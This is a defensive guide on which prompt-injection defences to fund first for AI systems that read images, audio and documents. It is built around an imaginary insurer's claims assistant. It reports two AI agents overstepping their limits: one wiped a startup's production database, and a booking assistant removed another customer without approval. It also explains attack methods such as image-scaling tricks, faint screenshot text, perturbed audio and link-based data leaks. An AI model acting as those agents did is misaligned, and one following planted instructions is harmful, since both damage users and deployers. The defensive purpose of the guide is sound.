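# Which defences against prompt injection to build first when deploying AI systems that read images, audio and documents

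## How instructions hidden in images, audio and documents can misdirect an AI system

Prompt injection is an attack in which content given to an AI model contains instructions that the model follows against the wishes of its operator or user. It affects applications built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The developer writes instructions for the model and combines them with material from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page, in a single prompt. If that material contains a command, the model may follow it too.

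Many of these models are now multimodal, meaning they accept photographs, scans, screenshots and recordings as well as text. Each kind of input gives an attacker another place to put a command. The organisation that uses such a system, called the deployer, usually relies on a model that another company developed.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, who types or speaks the hostile instruction. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instruction in something the system will read on someone's behalf. The US standards agency NIST (2025) draws this distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and notes that an indirect attack often harms the user. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter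 asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. Indirect injection is the main worry for a system that reads documents and pictures, because most of what it reads is untrusted content, meaning input that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered.

### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

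Security engineers have met a similar problem in databases. Applications send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and many websites used to build each command by pasting in text that a visitor had typed. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could then read or change the entire database. Parameterised queries removed the flaw. The application sends a command with a gap for the visitor's text and sends the text separately, so the database never interprets it as part of the command. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, but only after a decade of breaches.

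A language model has no equivalent of the gap. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. It processes the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV in the same way, as parts of one sequence. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion less likely and less harmful.

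Developers have tried to add a boundary between instructions and information by wrapping each part of the prompt in tags that name its source (operator, user, outside tool) and training the model to treat text from tools as information, never as orders. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much such tags affect what happens inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to identify a passage's tag from the model's internal activity alone. Then they applied the classifier to a conversation in which text written in the style of the model's own reasoning was inside user tags. On average, the classifier gave that text an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning, the same as with the correct tags, which showed that the text's style had outweighed its tag.

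The effect also correlated with real failures. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can operate other software) leak data, the success rate was 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about the source and rose to 70% where it measured the most. The most detailed measurements come from one small open model and all of them concern text, so they do not show what a differently built model could do. They suggest why labelling content as untrusted can make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out.

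### The routes that pictures, scans and recordings open

Documents are the oldest route for hidden instructions. A file can contain text that extraction software reads but a person does not see, because it is tiny, matches the background or is in a part of the file that no viewer displays. If the document is a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) converts the picture of the page into text, and the model receives a planted sentence in the same form as any other text in the prompt.

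Photographs and screenshots can carry text too, either in plain view or too faint for a person to notice. *Render Before Reading* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which instructions written into web pages, natural images and screenshots hijacked models that read images. Olejnik, a security researcher, describes a screenshot attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The attacker puts barely visible text in an image. When the user takes a screenshot and asks the assistant about it, OCR extracts the text and the assistant treats it like a request from the user. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser maker Brave, call indirect injection a systemic problem for AI browsers.

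Conversion can also create the hostile text. Many systems shrink large images before passing them to the model, which merges neighbouring pixels. Trail of Bits, a security firm, showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that an attacker can prepare a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows written instructions once the system shrinks it. An employee who opens the original picture therefore doesn't see what the model received. In the firm's demonstration on Google's Gemini command-line tool, such a picture led the system to send a user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The attack also depended on the connected software approving every action without asking the user. A Black Hat Europe session with the same title (2025) also listed audio transformations among the conversion steps that attackers can exploit.

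Older audio systems run speech recognition first and give the model a transcript. Newer models take in the sound itself, converted into tokens or numerical features that are combined with the text in one input, so there may be no transcript to check. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 of these newer models with recordings altered in ways that resembled natural reverberation. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, and the attacker did not need to know what the user would ask. The team also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to take unauthorised actions, including emailing out user information.

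For those numbers, Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's internal parameters. This is realistic for openly published models and for commercial ones with a close published relative, but the threat to a closed model with no such relative is less clear. A model also obeys the same instruction more or less readily depending on whether it arrives as text, image or audio. This difference is called the modality gap, and *Render Before Reading* tries to turn it into a defence.

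### One claim, from upload to payment

The running example is an imaginary insurer's claims assistant, which handles an assumed 200,000 claim files a year, or roughly 550 a day. It reads claimants' photographs, scanned documents and voice notes, looks up policy records, emails claimants and approves small payments.

Nearly everything in a claim file is untrusted content. A claimant who hides an instruction in a photograph is attempting indirect injection, because the assistant reads the file on the insurer's behalf. Voice notes are harder to classify, because a recording can be both evidence for the claim and a request to the assistant. A claimant may also submit a hidden instruction unknowingly, since a garage or a fraudster could have altered the repair estimate before the claimant uploaded it.

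Suppose a motorist uploads a photograph of a dented door, a scanned estimate and a voice note to an insurer's website. At intake, when the website receives the files, the insurer can refuse unusual file types and oversized images, record who supplied each item, and begin screening (checking content for hostile instructions before the model acts on it).

Software then converts the files by resizing the photograph, running OCR on the estimate and perhaps transcribing the voice note. Conversion can reveal instructions that a check on the original upload misses, so the insurer should screen the converted version as well. It can also keep that version for staff to inspect or, as Trail of Bits recommends, avoid shrinking images by limiting the dimensions of uploads.

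The application then assembles the prompt from the insurer's instructions, the policy record and the converted files, and sends it to the model. Yeo and Choi (2025), in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, identify this step as the critical point because it combines planted text with trusted text. Defences here include marking the claimant's material as untrusted and using a model trained to resist embedded commands. Both make the model less likely to follow those commands but can't guarantee that it won't.

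The model outputs only text or structured data. To look up a policy or approve a payment, it produces a tool request, which ordinary software carries out. That software can restrict lookups to the policy named in the claim, reject any payment above £300 (an illustrative figure), or hold a request until an employee approves it. Such limits are called containment, and the software enforces them whatever the model has been told. The principle for setting them is least privilege, which means giving the system only the access its current task needs.

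The outbound channels, the routes by which data can leave the system, come last. Email is the obvious one for the claims assistant, but a linked image can also leak data. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, describes a scenario in which hidden instructions on a web page cause a model to insert an image link into its answer, and the link leaks a private conversation. The insurer can allow email only to the address on the policy and strip links and remote images from every message. Logs along the whole path let staff notice an attack and reconstruct what happened.

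Yeo and Choi present a similar map of stages and defences, but they compiled it from other people's proposals and did not test the defences. The map is useful for finding places to intervene, but it does not show which to fund first.

### What the developer can build and what the deployer can build

The insurer does not control all of these points. Only the model's developer can decide how to train the model, including which sources of instruction take priority in a conflict. Running detectors on the model's internal activity requires access to its internals, which only the developer has when the model is rented. An insurer that rents a model can compare suppliers on this work, ask for test results and change supplier, but it cannot do the work itself. A deployer that runs an openly published model on its own machines can do more of this work, if it has the staff.

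The deployer's share of the work is mostly established security engineering. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* makes deployers responsible for isolating the system from other software, limiting it to least-privilege access, checking inputs and outputs, monitoring, and keeping audit logs. The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, so it suits its members to leave deployers much of the work. Still, the division makes sense because deployers know things that a model developer has no way of knowing, such as an insurer's knowledge that a motor claim never requires a look at somebody else's medical records.

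A developer may include screening with the model, a specialist firm may sell it, or the deployer may run its own. The Forum warns that a compromised tool can feed hostile instructions straight back to the model, so suppliers of connected tools also have a role.

### What an attacker could gain from the claims assistant

NIST sorts the goals of indirect attacks into breaches of integrity, privacy and availability. For the insurer they would look something like this:

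- Approval of a payment on a false or inflated claim, perhaps repeated across many claims small enough to avoid review.
- A misleading summary that leaves out signs of fraud, so that an employee approves the claim in good faith.
- Other customers' policy records, sent out by email or through a link.
- Fraudulent messages to claimants from the insurer's real address, for example with a link to a false login page.
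- Delay, if planted text sets the assistant to long pointless tasks or stops it using the policy lookup.
- A lasting foothold, if the assistant copies the instruction into its notes and reads it again when it reopens the file.

A cap limits the loss from any one false payment, but there is no similar limit on a leak of policy records if the assistant can search the whole customer database. David C advises deployers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

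### How testers measure an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that make the system do what the attacker wanted. Its meaning depends on what the testers count as a success. In one experiment with an agent, Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded a secret file to an outside server. Yeo and Choi started with a much looser definition, under which the model only had to acknowledge the hostile instruction, although their results list acknowledgement followed by refusal as partial success. One product may therefore be much safer than another with the same published rate.

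The rate also applies to a single attempt, and attackers can try again. As an illustration, if each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure.

A static attack comes from a fixed set written without regard to the defence being tested. Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, which makes them useful for checking whether an update has made a system worse. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the attack in response to how the defended system behaves. Adaptive tests take more effort to run but come closer to what a determined fraudster would do.

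A good score on a static test can reflect the choice of attacks more than the strength of the defence. In the secret-file experiment, ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. When Ye and colleagues added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to 56–70% on all of them. To get this increase, the team only had to use a type of attack that the models' training had apparently not covered. It did not revise its attacks between attempts, as it would have in an adaptive test.

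NIST recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, but notes that evaluations are often weaker because this work is difficult and takes time. Before relying on a success rate a supplier reports, a deployer should ask which attacks the testers used, whether they knew which defence was in place, and how many times they could revise their attacks.

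## How to rank defences by risk and cost

A deployer with a limited budget needs a common measure for comparing defences. The usual one is expected annual loss:

Expected annual loss = attack attempts a year × chance that each succeeds × loss from a success

A defence is worth the amount by which it reduces the expected yearly loss, and it pays for itself if that amount exceeds its yearly cost. The loss still expected once the chosen defences are in place is the residual risk.

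The insurer with the claims assistant should do the calculation separately for each kind of harm and then add the results, because a defence such as a payment cap reduces only some kinds of harm.

### Which factor each defence changes

Some defences reduce the number of attempts. For example, the insurer could accept uploads only from logged-in policyholders, or refuse file types it never needs. Other defences reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. These include screening, marking claimants' material as untrusted, choosing a model that resists embedded commands, and asking an employee to approve an action.

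Least privilege, payment caps and restrictions on outbound channels mainly reduce the loss from a successful attack. So do monitoring and recovery, because staff who notice fraud after a day can stop payments that might otherwise continue for a month.

A defence can affect more than one factor. An employee who reviews large payments will stop some false ones and reduce others. The insurer can record this as a lower chance that an attack succeeds or as a smaller average loss, but recording the same improvement under both counts the benefit twice.

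Attackers also respond to defences. A cap on each payment may lead a fraudster to submit ten small claims instead of one large one, which raises the number of attempts while reducing the loss from each. The insurer therefore has to re-estimate all three factors after each change. An adaptive test is a better guide to the chance of success than a supplier's static test.

### What a defence costs

The cost of a screening tool includes the staff time spent on false alarms as well as the supplier's price. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 1% of the insurer's 200,000 claim files a year and an employee needs ten minutes to clear each one. The insurer then spends about 330 hours a year checking harmless files, and 2,000 honest claimants wait longer.

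Lost usefulness is easy to overlook because it is never billed. If tighter access left the assistant unable to finish 5% of files, and each of those took an employee ten extra minutes (again assumed figures), the insurer would lose almost 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. Leaving these hours out of a comparison will tilt it towards strict limits on the assistant, just as leaving out false alarms will tilt it towards screening.

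The insurer also needs to spread one-off costs over the years it will use the defence. For example, an access project that cost $120,000 to build, lasted three years and needed $20,000 of maintenance a year would cost $60,000 a year.

### Two defences, valued separately and together

If an organisation faces 50 attempts a year, 10% of them succeed and each success costs $40,000, the expected annual loss is 50 × 10% × $40,000 = $200,000. These figures are illustrative assumptions.

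The organisation is considering two defences. Screening would cost $30,000 a year and halve the chance that an attack succeeds. Tighter access would cost $60,000 a year and cut the loss from each successful attack by 80%, to $8,000.

| Choice | Expected loss remaining | Loss avoided | Yearly cost | Net benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |
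| Screening only | $100,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | 3.3 |
| Tighter access only | $40,000 | $160,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | 2.7 |
| Both | $20,000 | $180,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | 2.0 |

Screening has the higher benefit per dollar, but tighter access has the higher net benefit. Which measure to use depends on the budget. With only $30,000, the organisation can't afford the access project, so it should buy screening. With $60,000, it can tighten access instead, which costs $30,000 more than screening and avoids another $60,000 of loss. That is a good purchase unless some other project would return more than two dollars for each dollar spent.

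The two savings can't be added together, because their sum of $260,000 is more than the organisation stood to lose. Once the organisation has tightened access, the expected loss falls to $40,000, so screening can save only $20,000 and is no longer worth its $30,000 cost.

Buying defences one at a time can also lead the organisation to a worse result. Suppose it ranks them by benefit per dollar and buys screening first. Tighter access would then cut the remaining loss from $100,000 to $20,000, saving $80,000 for $60,000, so the organisation buys that too. Each purchase made sense at the time, but the net benefit of the pair is $10,000 lower than that of tighter access alone. The organisation could avoid this by comparing whole combinations before it buys anything. Two defences give only four combinations and five give 32, so a spreadsheet is enough. If the screening contract comes up for renewal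 each year, the organisation can also correct the mistake by dropping screening then.

The figure for both defences also assumes that screening stops half of all attacks whatever else is in place. Screening adds less than the table shows if it mostly catches attacks that the access limits would have made harmless, and more if it mostly catches attacks that use the one outbound channel still open. Two screening tools can overlap in the same way. If each halves the chance of a successful attack and their failures are unrelated, together they cut it to a quarter, but if both miss the same attacks, the second tool adds nothing.

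### The Gordon–Loeb limit on total spending

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) examines how much to spend on defences in total. It assumes that spending more lowers the chance of a breach, but that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, it finds that the best level of spending is never more than about 37% of the expected loss without any spending.

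A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose each extra dollar removes the same small percentage of whatever loss remains. Let E be the expected loss with no spending, z the amount spent, and k a measure of how effective the spending is. The organisation wants to minimise the remaining loss plus the spending:

E·e^(−kz) + z

It should stop when one more dollar avoids exactly one dollar of loss, which happens when k·E·e^(−kz) = 1. Solving for z and dividing by E gives the best spending as a share of the expected loss:

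z/E = ln(kE) / (kE)

This share is never greater than 1/e, or about 36.8%, whatever the value of kE. If kE is 1 or less, even the first dollar avoids no more than a dollar of loss, so the best amount to spend is nothing. An organisation that treats 37% as a target will therefore usually overspend.

For the organisation in the worked example, the ceiling is about $73,600. Tighter access alone costs less than that and the two defences together cost more, so the ceiling agrees with the table. The agreement is partly luck, because Gordon and Loeb assume that spending can rise a dollar at a time, whereas spending on real defences often rises in large steps. If tighter access were the only defence available and cost $100,000, the organisation would spend half its expected loss, which is above the ceiling, and still be $60,000 better off.

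The limit also depends on the shape of the curve. Jan Willemson (2006) constructed a curve that met Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but under which the best choice was to spend up to 50% of the expected loss. With slightly looser conditions, he found cases close to 100%. Gordon and Loeb also set aside catastrophic losses and assumed that an organisation cares only about its average result. They counted only the organisation's own losses, so harm to a claimant whose medical records leak would not be included unless the insurer had to pay for it. The 37% figure is best used as a warning that a proposal to spend nearly the whole expected loss on defences needs an unusually good explanation.

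Another of Gordon and Loeb's results may matter more for prompt injection. In one of the two families, spending achieves very little when a breach is almost certain, so it can be best to spend nothing on protecting the most vulnerable information. Their model covers only spending that changes the chance of a breach, so an organisation in that position may still have good reason to spend on reducing the loss.

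### Faults of red-amber-green matrices

Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a red, amber or green label in each cell. Louis Anthony Cox Jr.'s *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) describes the mathematical faults of these grids, the main one being that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

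Suppose a grid treats ten or more successful attacks a year as frequent and $10,000 or more per attack as severe. A risk that is both frequent and severe is red, a risk that is only one of these is amber, and any other is green. Nine attacks a year at $90,000 each would be amber and cost $810,000, while eleven at $11,000 each would be red and cost $121,000. An organisation that dealt with red risks first would therefore start with the risk that costs about a seventh as much.

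A grid with more cells makes such reversals less extreme but does not remove them. Cox found that the problem is worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The claims assistant plausibly fits this pattern, because small false payments are likely to be more common than a leak of the customer database.

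Matrices are also bad at showing what a defence achieves. The organisation in the worked example starts with five successful attacks a year at $40,000 each, which is amber on this grid. Screening halves the number of successful attacks to two and a half, but the risk stays amber, so the $100,000 saving doesn't show. Tighter access cuts the loss per attack to $8,000, which happens to cross the threshold and turn the risk green. The colours don't show cost either, and nobody can add up three amber risks to see whether they outweigh a red one.

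Risk matrices are useful because they are quick, they get people to list their risks, and they may be adequate for separating trivial risks from serious ones. People who prefer them can fairly object that a figure such as $200,000 looks far more precise than the guesses behind it.

### Using ranges when the data are poor

That objection is a good reason to replace single figures with ranges. Few organisations know how many injection attempts they face, and a later section looks at the little data that exists. Often, though, a deployer only needs to know whether the number is above or below a threshold.

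If the number of attempts varies in the worked example while all the assumed costs and effects stay the same, the choice with the highest net benefit changes as follows.

| Attempts a year | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | Neither defence |
| 15 to 25 | Screening only |
| 25 to 75 | Tighter access only |
| More than 75 | Both |

An organisation can choose between the two defences even if it can only narrow its estimate to between 30 and 70. If the estimate runs from 10 to 200, the range is too wide to decide, and the organisation might do well to spend a little on logging or testing before it buys either defence.

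When all three factors are uncertain, the organisation can run a simulation, in which software repeatedly picks a value from each range and multiplies them. Suppose the ranges are 10 to 200 attempts a year, a 2% to 20% chance of success, and a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 per success. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $2,000 a year and the three highest $4 million, which is too wide a range to be useful. But all three factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

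If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the three factors are independent and lognormal, the expected annual loss has a 90% chance of falling between about $10,000 and $820,000. (A lognormal factor is as likely to be double its median as half of it.) The median expected loss is about $89,000, but the mean is about $221,000 because a few very bad cases raise it.

In roughly 38% of these cases, neither defence would pay for itself. Tighter access still has the highest average net benefit, at about $117,000, compared with $109,000 for both defences together and $80,000 for screening alone. This makes a fairly strong case for buying at least tighter access, but the $8,000 difference between tighter access alone and both defences is too small to rely on.

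Several people should estimate the ranges separately, using fraud records and logs where they exist. People tend to make such ranges too narrow, so it helps to ask each estimator what could put the true figure outside their range.

An average can also hide a loss the organisation could not survive. Five successful attacks a year costing $40,000 each give an expected annual loss of $200,000, and so does a 5% annual chance of a single $4 million loss. A small company might absorb the first and go bankrupt from the second. It should first decide which losses it can't accept, however unlikely, pay for defences against those, and use expected loss to rank the other defences.

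### The case that no general order exists

In the worked example, the ranking of the two defences reverses when the number of attempts rises from 20 to 50, even though their prices stay the same. The ranking also depends on which defences the organisation already has. Screening brings a net gain of $70,000 to an organisation with neither defence, but a net loss of $10,000 to one that has already tightened access. Anyone who publishes a single ranking for all organisations does so without knowing each one's attackers, possible losses, costs or existing defences.

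NIST drafted priorities for AI security and later reconsidered them. In December 2025 its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of every kind, contained 106 outcomes, such as managing the identities and credentials of users, services and hardware. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) proposed priorities for these outcomes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

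A rating of 1 meant high priority, for outcomes to address immediately as far as resources allow. A 2 meant moderate priority, for outcomes to address next. A 3 meant "foundational", for generally important outcomes that may be less urgent, although Megas and colleagues warned readers not to take it as low priority. An outcome's rating could differ between areas. Understanding legal, regulatory and contractual requirements, for instance, was rated 3 for securing AI systems and 1 for using AI in defence.

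Megas and colleagues called setting priorities "a subjective exercise" based on expert judgement and observations in the field, and said that organisations could raise or lower the ratings to suit their needs. The ratings did not reflect how difficult an outcome was to achieve, so they were closer to the colours of a risk matrix than to a comparison of benefits and costs. The outcomes are also much broader than a choice between, say, screening images and capping payments. Even if everyone agreed on the ratings, a deployer would still have to do most of the work of ranking defences against prompt injection.

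By April 2026, NIST preferred to drop the ratings. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a meeting with outside experts, listed four options: keep three levels with clearer definitions, add a fourth level for work that should come first, replace the ratings with a measure of how much AI changes ordinary security practice, or remove them.

The most obvious problem with a single set of ratings is that users have different priorities. Hospitals, shops and operators of critical infrastructure use AI in different ways, follow different rules and have different levels of experience. Ratings that are reasonable on average might not fit any of them well.

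NIST also worried about the effect on budgets. Security managers may use the document to justify requests for money, and if an organisation's most urgent task has the lowest rating, a finance director can cite NIST as a reason to refuse. The ratings could do this harm even though NIST allows organisations to change them.

Fixed ratings would also make the document go out of date, because AI is developing so quickly that today's special priorities may soon be ordinary practice. Many organisations use several of these profiles at once. If their ratings conflict, each organisation will settle the conflict in its own way, and organisations in the same sector could lose the common vocabulary the profiles are supposed to give them. NIST pointed out that its existing profiles for satellite networks and for navigation and timing systems have no ratings.

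The wording of the scale also caused trouble, because the lowest level was labelled "Foundational" and for some organisations the foundations are the most critical part. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides for the April meeting, shows how much a rating depends on what the scale measures. For securing AI systems, the outcome on identities and credentials had the top rating under the existing scheme, but NIST marked it "minimal" under the scheme based on how far AI changes ordinary practice. Both ratings can be right, because an old and well-understood defence may be the most urgent one to install.

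### Why some organisations still need a default

Without the ratings, an organisation that has no security specialists still has to decide what to do first, and it will make its own subjective judgement with much less knowledge than the people who wrote the draft. NIST said that more than 6,500 people had joined the community contributing to the profile, whereas a small insurer might have one IT manager. If all 106 outcomes appear equally important, that manager may start with the cheapest, the most familiar or whichever one a supplier is selling.

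NIST accepted part of this argument, acknowledging that priorities can help organisations with limited resources decide what to address first. Its summary of the feedback also gives the reply some support. The main themes were requests for different terms, an extra level, clearer definitions, and explanations of the method and of why one outcome had different ratings in different areas. None of these was a request to remove the ratings. The summary doesn't show how many people held each view, but it suggests that many commenters wanted better ratings.

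Another part of the problem is that Megas and colleagues assumed the profile's readers would already have a cybersecurity programme. NIST is also preparing more detailed sets of controls for particular uses of AI, including generative systems and agents, but its method for these is designed for organisations that have an explicit tolerance for risk, know NIST's existing catalogue of controls and have a process for assessing them. These sets are not a good substitute for general ratings, because the organisations that most need a default are the least likely to meet those conditions.

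NIST's reasons work well against a single set of ratings for every user of AI, but less well against a default order of defences for a narrow class of deployment. Insurers whose assistants read uploads from claimants and make small payments have similar attackers, tools and possible losses, so a sensible order for one is likely to be a fair starting point for another. NIST's worry about budgets still applies, but whoever writes a default can reduce the danger by stating the assumptions behind it and when to depart from it. In the worked example, the default might be to tighten access first unless the organisation expects fewer than 25 attempts a year. A manager with little expertise could follow that rule, and one with better information could see when to ignore it.

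NIST has not yet settled the question. Its April slides listed an initial public draft as the next step after the meetings. In August, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reported on a January meeting. The themes it listed included the stability of the profile over time, which fits the case against ratings, and ideas for specific risk-based guidance, which fits the case for a default.

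The project now has a different name, probably because of an executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and links to the December 2025 draft. The only published draft therefore still contains the ratings, although NIST has said it would prefer to remove them.

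## The view that the first decision is what the system may be used for

An organisation can reduce its expected loss by giving the system less to do, as well as by adding defences. An assistant with no way to approve payments can't approve a false one, whatever instructions a claimant hides in a photograph. Some security agencies therefore want organisations to decide what an AI system may be used for before spending money on protecting it.

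### What the six agencies recommend

The fullest statement of this view is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. The Directorate wrote it with the NCSC, two American agencies (CISA and the NSA) and the national cyber centres of Canada and New Zealand. It concerns agents, so it applies to the claims assistant.

The agencies tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest looking for a safer way to do the same work, or dropping a process that has little value. The insurer might be able to replace many voice notes with a web form that has boxes for the date, registration number and amount, which would also remove a route for hidden instructions.

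Organisations that do use an agent should introduce it in phases, adding access and autonomy as they learn how it behaves and withdrawing them after failures. Until security practices, tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Two incidents show why reversibility matters even when nobody is attacking. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* describes an agent that wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. Restricting what a system may do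 reduces losses from such mistakes as well as from prompt injection.

David C of the NCSC goes further, saying that if a system's security can't tolerate the residual risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. For the insurer, changing the bank account that receives a large settlement might be such a case.

The agencies are less clear about whether low-risk tasks are a permanent limit or a starting point. In their introduction, they say agents should be used "only" for such tasks, and that word is still in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September. But in their conclusion they tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, and they also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any.

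More recent British advice fits the second reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that on 20 August the NCSC advised organisations to work out first how much autonomy a system needs. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC asks for additional safeguards where an organisation could not tolerate the consequences of failure. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

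The insurer's claim files contain bank details, home addresses and sometimes medical reports, so a literal ban on sensitive tasks would keep the assistant away from nearly all of them. The plan below instead starts with low-risk tasks.

### The ordinary security measures in Appendix A

Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts more than 100 recommendations in the guidance. Few organisations could pay for them all at once, and the agencies don't rank them. The closest they come to a ranking is Appendix A, which lists 18 measures they call prerequisites for using agents, almost all of them ordinary security work.

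| Measures in Appendix A | What they could mean for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Strong authentication, with temporary credentials in place of permanent ones | The assistant has its own identity, and a stolen key stops working when the job ends |
| Least privilege, with access limited by resource, operation and time | The assistant can read one policy record while it works on that claim |
| A sandbox (an isolated environment) with encryption, rate limits and cleaning of inputs | A hijacked assistant can't reach the payroll system or flood the policy database with requests |
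| Secure protocols, safe defaults and checks that messages are intact and recent | An attacker can't alter a payment request in transit or send an old one again |
| Secure development, a narrow scope and control of outside components | The insurer knows who supplied its file converter and what the converter can do |
| Threat modelling and a design that makes the system's behaviour visible | Staff have listed the ways a claimant could misuse the assistant and can see what it did |
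| Existing governance rules and a tested incident plan | Someone has the authority to stop the assistant and has practised doing so |

One argument for paying for these before anything specific to AI is that they also protect the rest of the organisation. Suppose temporary credentials cost the insurer £20,000 a year and prevent expected annual losses of £12,000 from prompt injection and £30,000 from stolen passwords elsewhere in the company. Their net benefit is £22,000 a year, but they would appear to lose £8,000 a year if the insurer counted only prompt injection.

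The second benefit may be growing. The NCSC news release *Cyber chief* warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. Attackers can use such AI against an insurer that has no AI system of its own.

AI-specific defences also depend on ordinary ones. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted identity. A product that screens incoming invoices for hostile text might never detect this attack.

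Appendix A is still a weak guide to spending. It gives no costs or estimates of benefit, and some of its measures do more against prompt injection than others. Authentication can prove that a payment request came from the assistant, but not that the assistant had a good reason to make it. Least privilege and the sandbox do more, because they still apply after a planted instruction has worked. An insurer that can't afford the whole list should probably start with those two, and one that already has most of it can move on to other defences sooner.

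### Which of the claims assistant's tasks start and which wait

Applied to the claims assistant, the approach might produce the following stages. They are an illustration, as the agencies don't discuss insurance claims.

| Stage | Tasks | Worst likely result of a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggest | Sort documents, transcribe voice notes, list missing papers, draft a summary for an employee | An employee approves a false claim because the summary is misleading |
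| 2. Take small, reversible actions | Look up the policy named in the claim, move the file to a queue, send a fixed request for a missing document | A delayed claim, a needless request, or a summary distorted by selective use of the policy |
| 3. Make small payments | Approve payments of up to £300 without an employee | Many false payments, each below the cap |
| Not yet planned | Search all customer records, write free-form emails, change bank details, reject claims | A mass leak, fraudulent emails from the insurer's address, or a diverted settlement |

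In the first stage the system has no tools, so it is less like an agent and more like what the agencies call generative AI, which produces material for people to use. This stage still carries risk, because an employee who reads only the summary is in effect leaving the decision on the claim to the model's output. The employee therefore needs to see the photographs and documents too.

Starting here also saves money on defences. An assistant that can't send email doesn't need email controls, so the insurer can postpone paying for them until the second stage. Because the decision takes a few meetings, it can come before any purchase, even if the insurer later concludes that its largest budget should go elsewhere.

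### What evidence would let a task move up

The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand a system's role, but they give no thresholds. The insurer can set one for ordinary mistakes by having the assistant record which small payments it would approve while employees make the real decisions, then comparing the two sets of decisions.

If 3,000 randomly chosen claims produced no serious error, the insurer could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. (At a rate of exactly 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%.)

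That result would be weak evidence of how well the assistant resists attacks, because most claimants are honest and a fraudster can choose the file most likely to fool it. The insurer also needs an adaptive test. But the agencies warn that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes of wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This is a problem for the agencies' own position, because an organisation that waited for proof of safety might never move a task up.

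A workable rule would give more weight to the worst the assistant could do, which the insurer can work out from its permissions, than to a measured attack success rate. The insurer might allow payments without an employee once it could show that:

- The largest loss before staff would notice is one it has agreed to accept.
- Testers using adaptive attacks did not find a way to exceed that loss.
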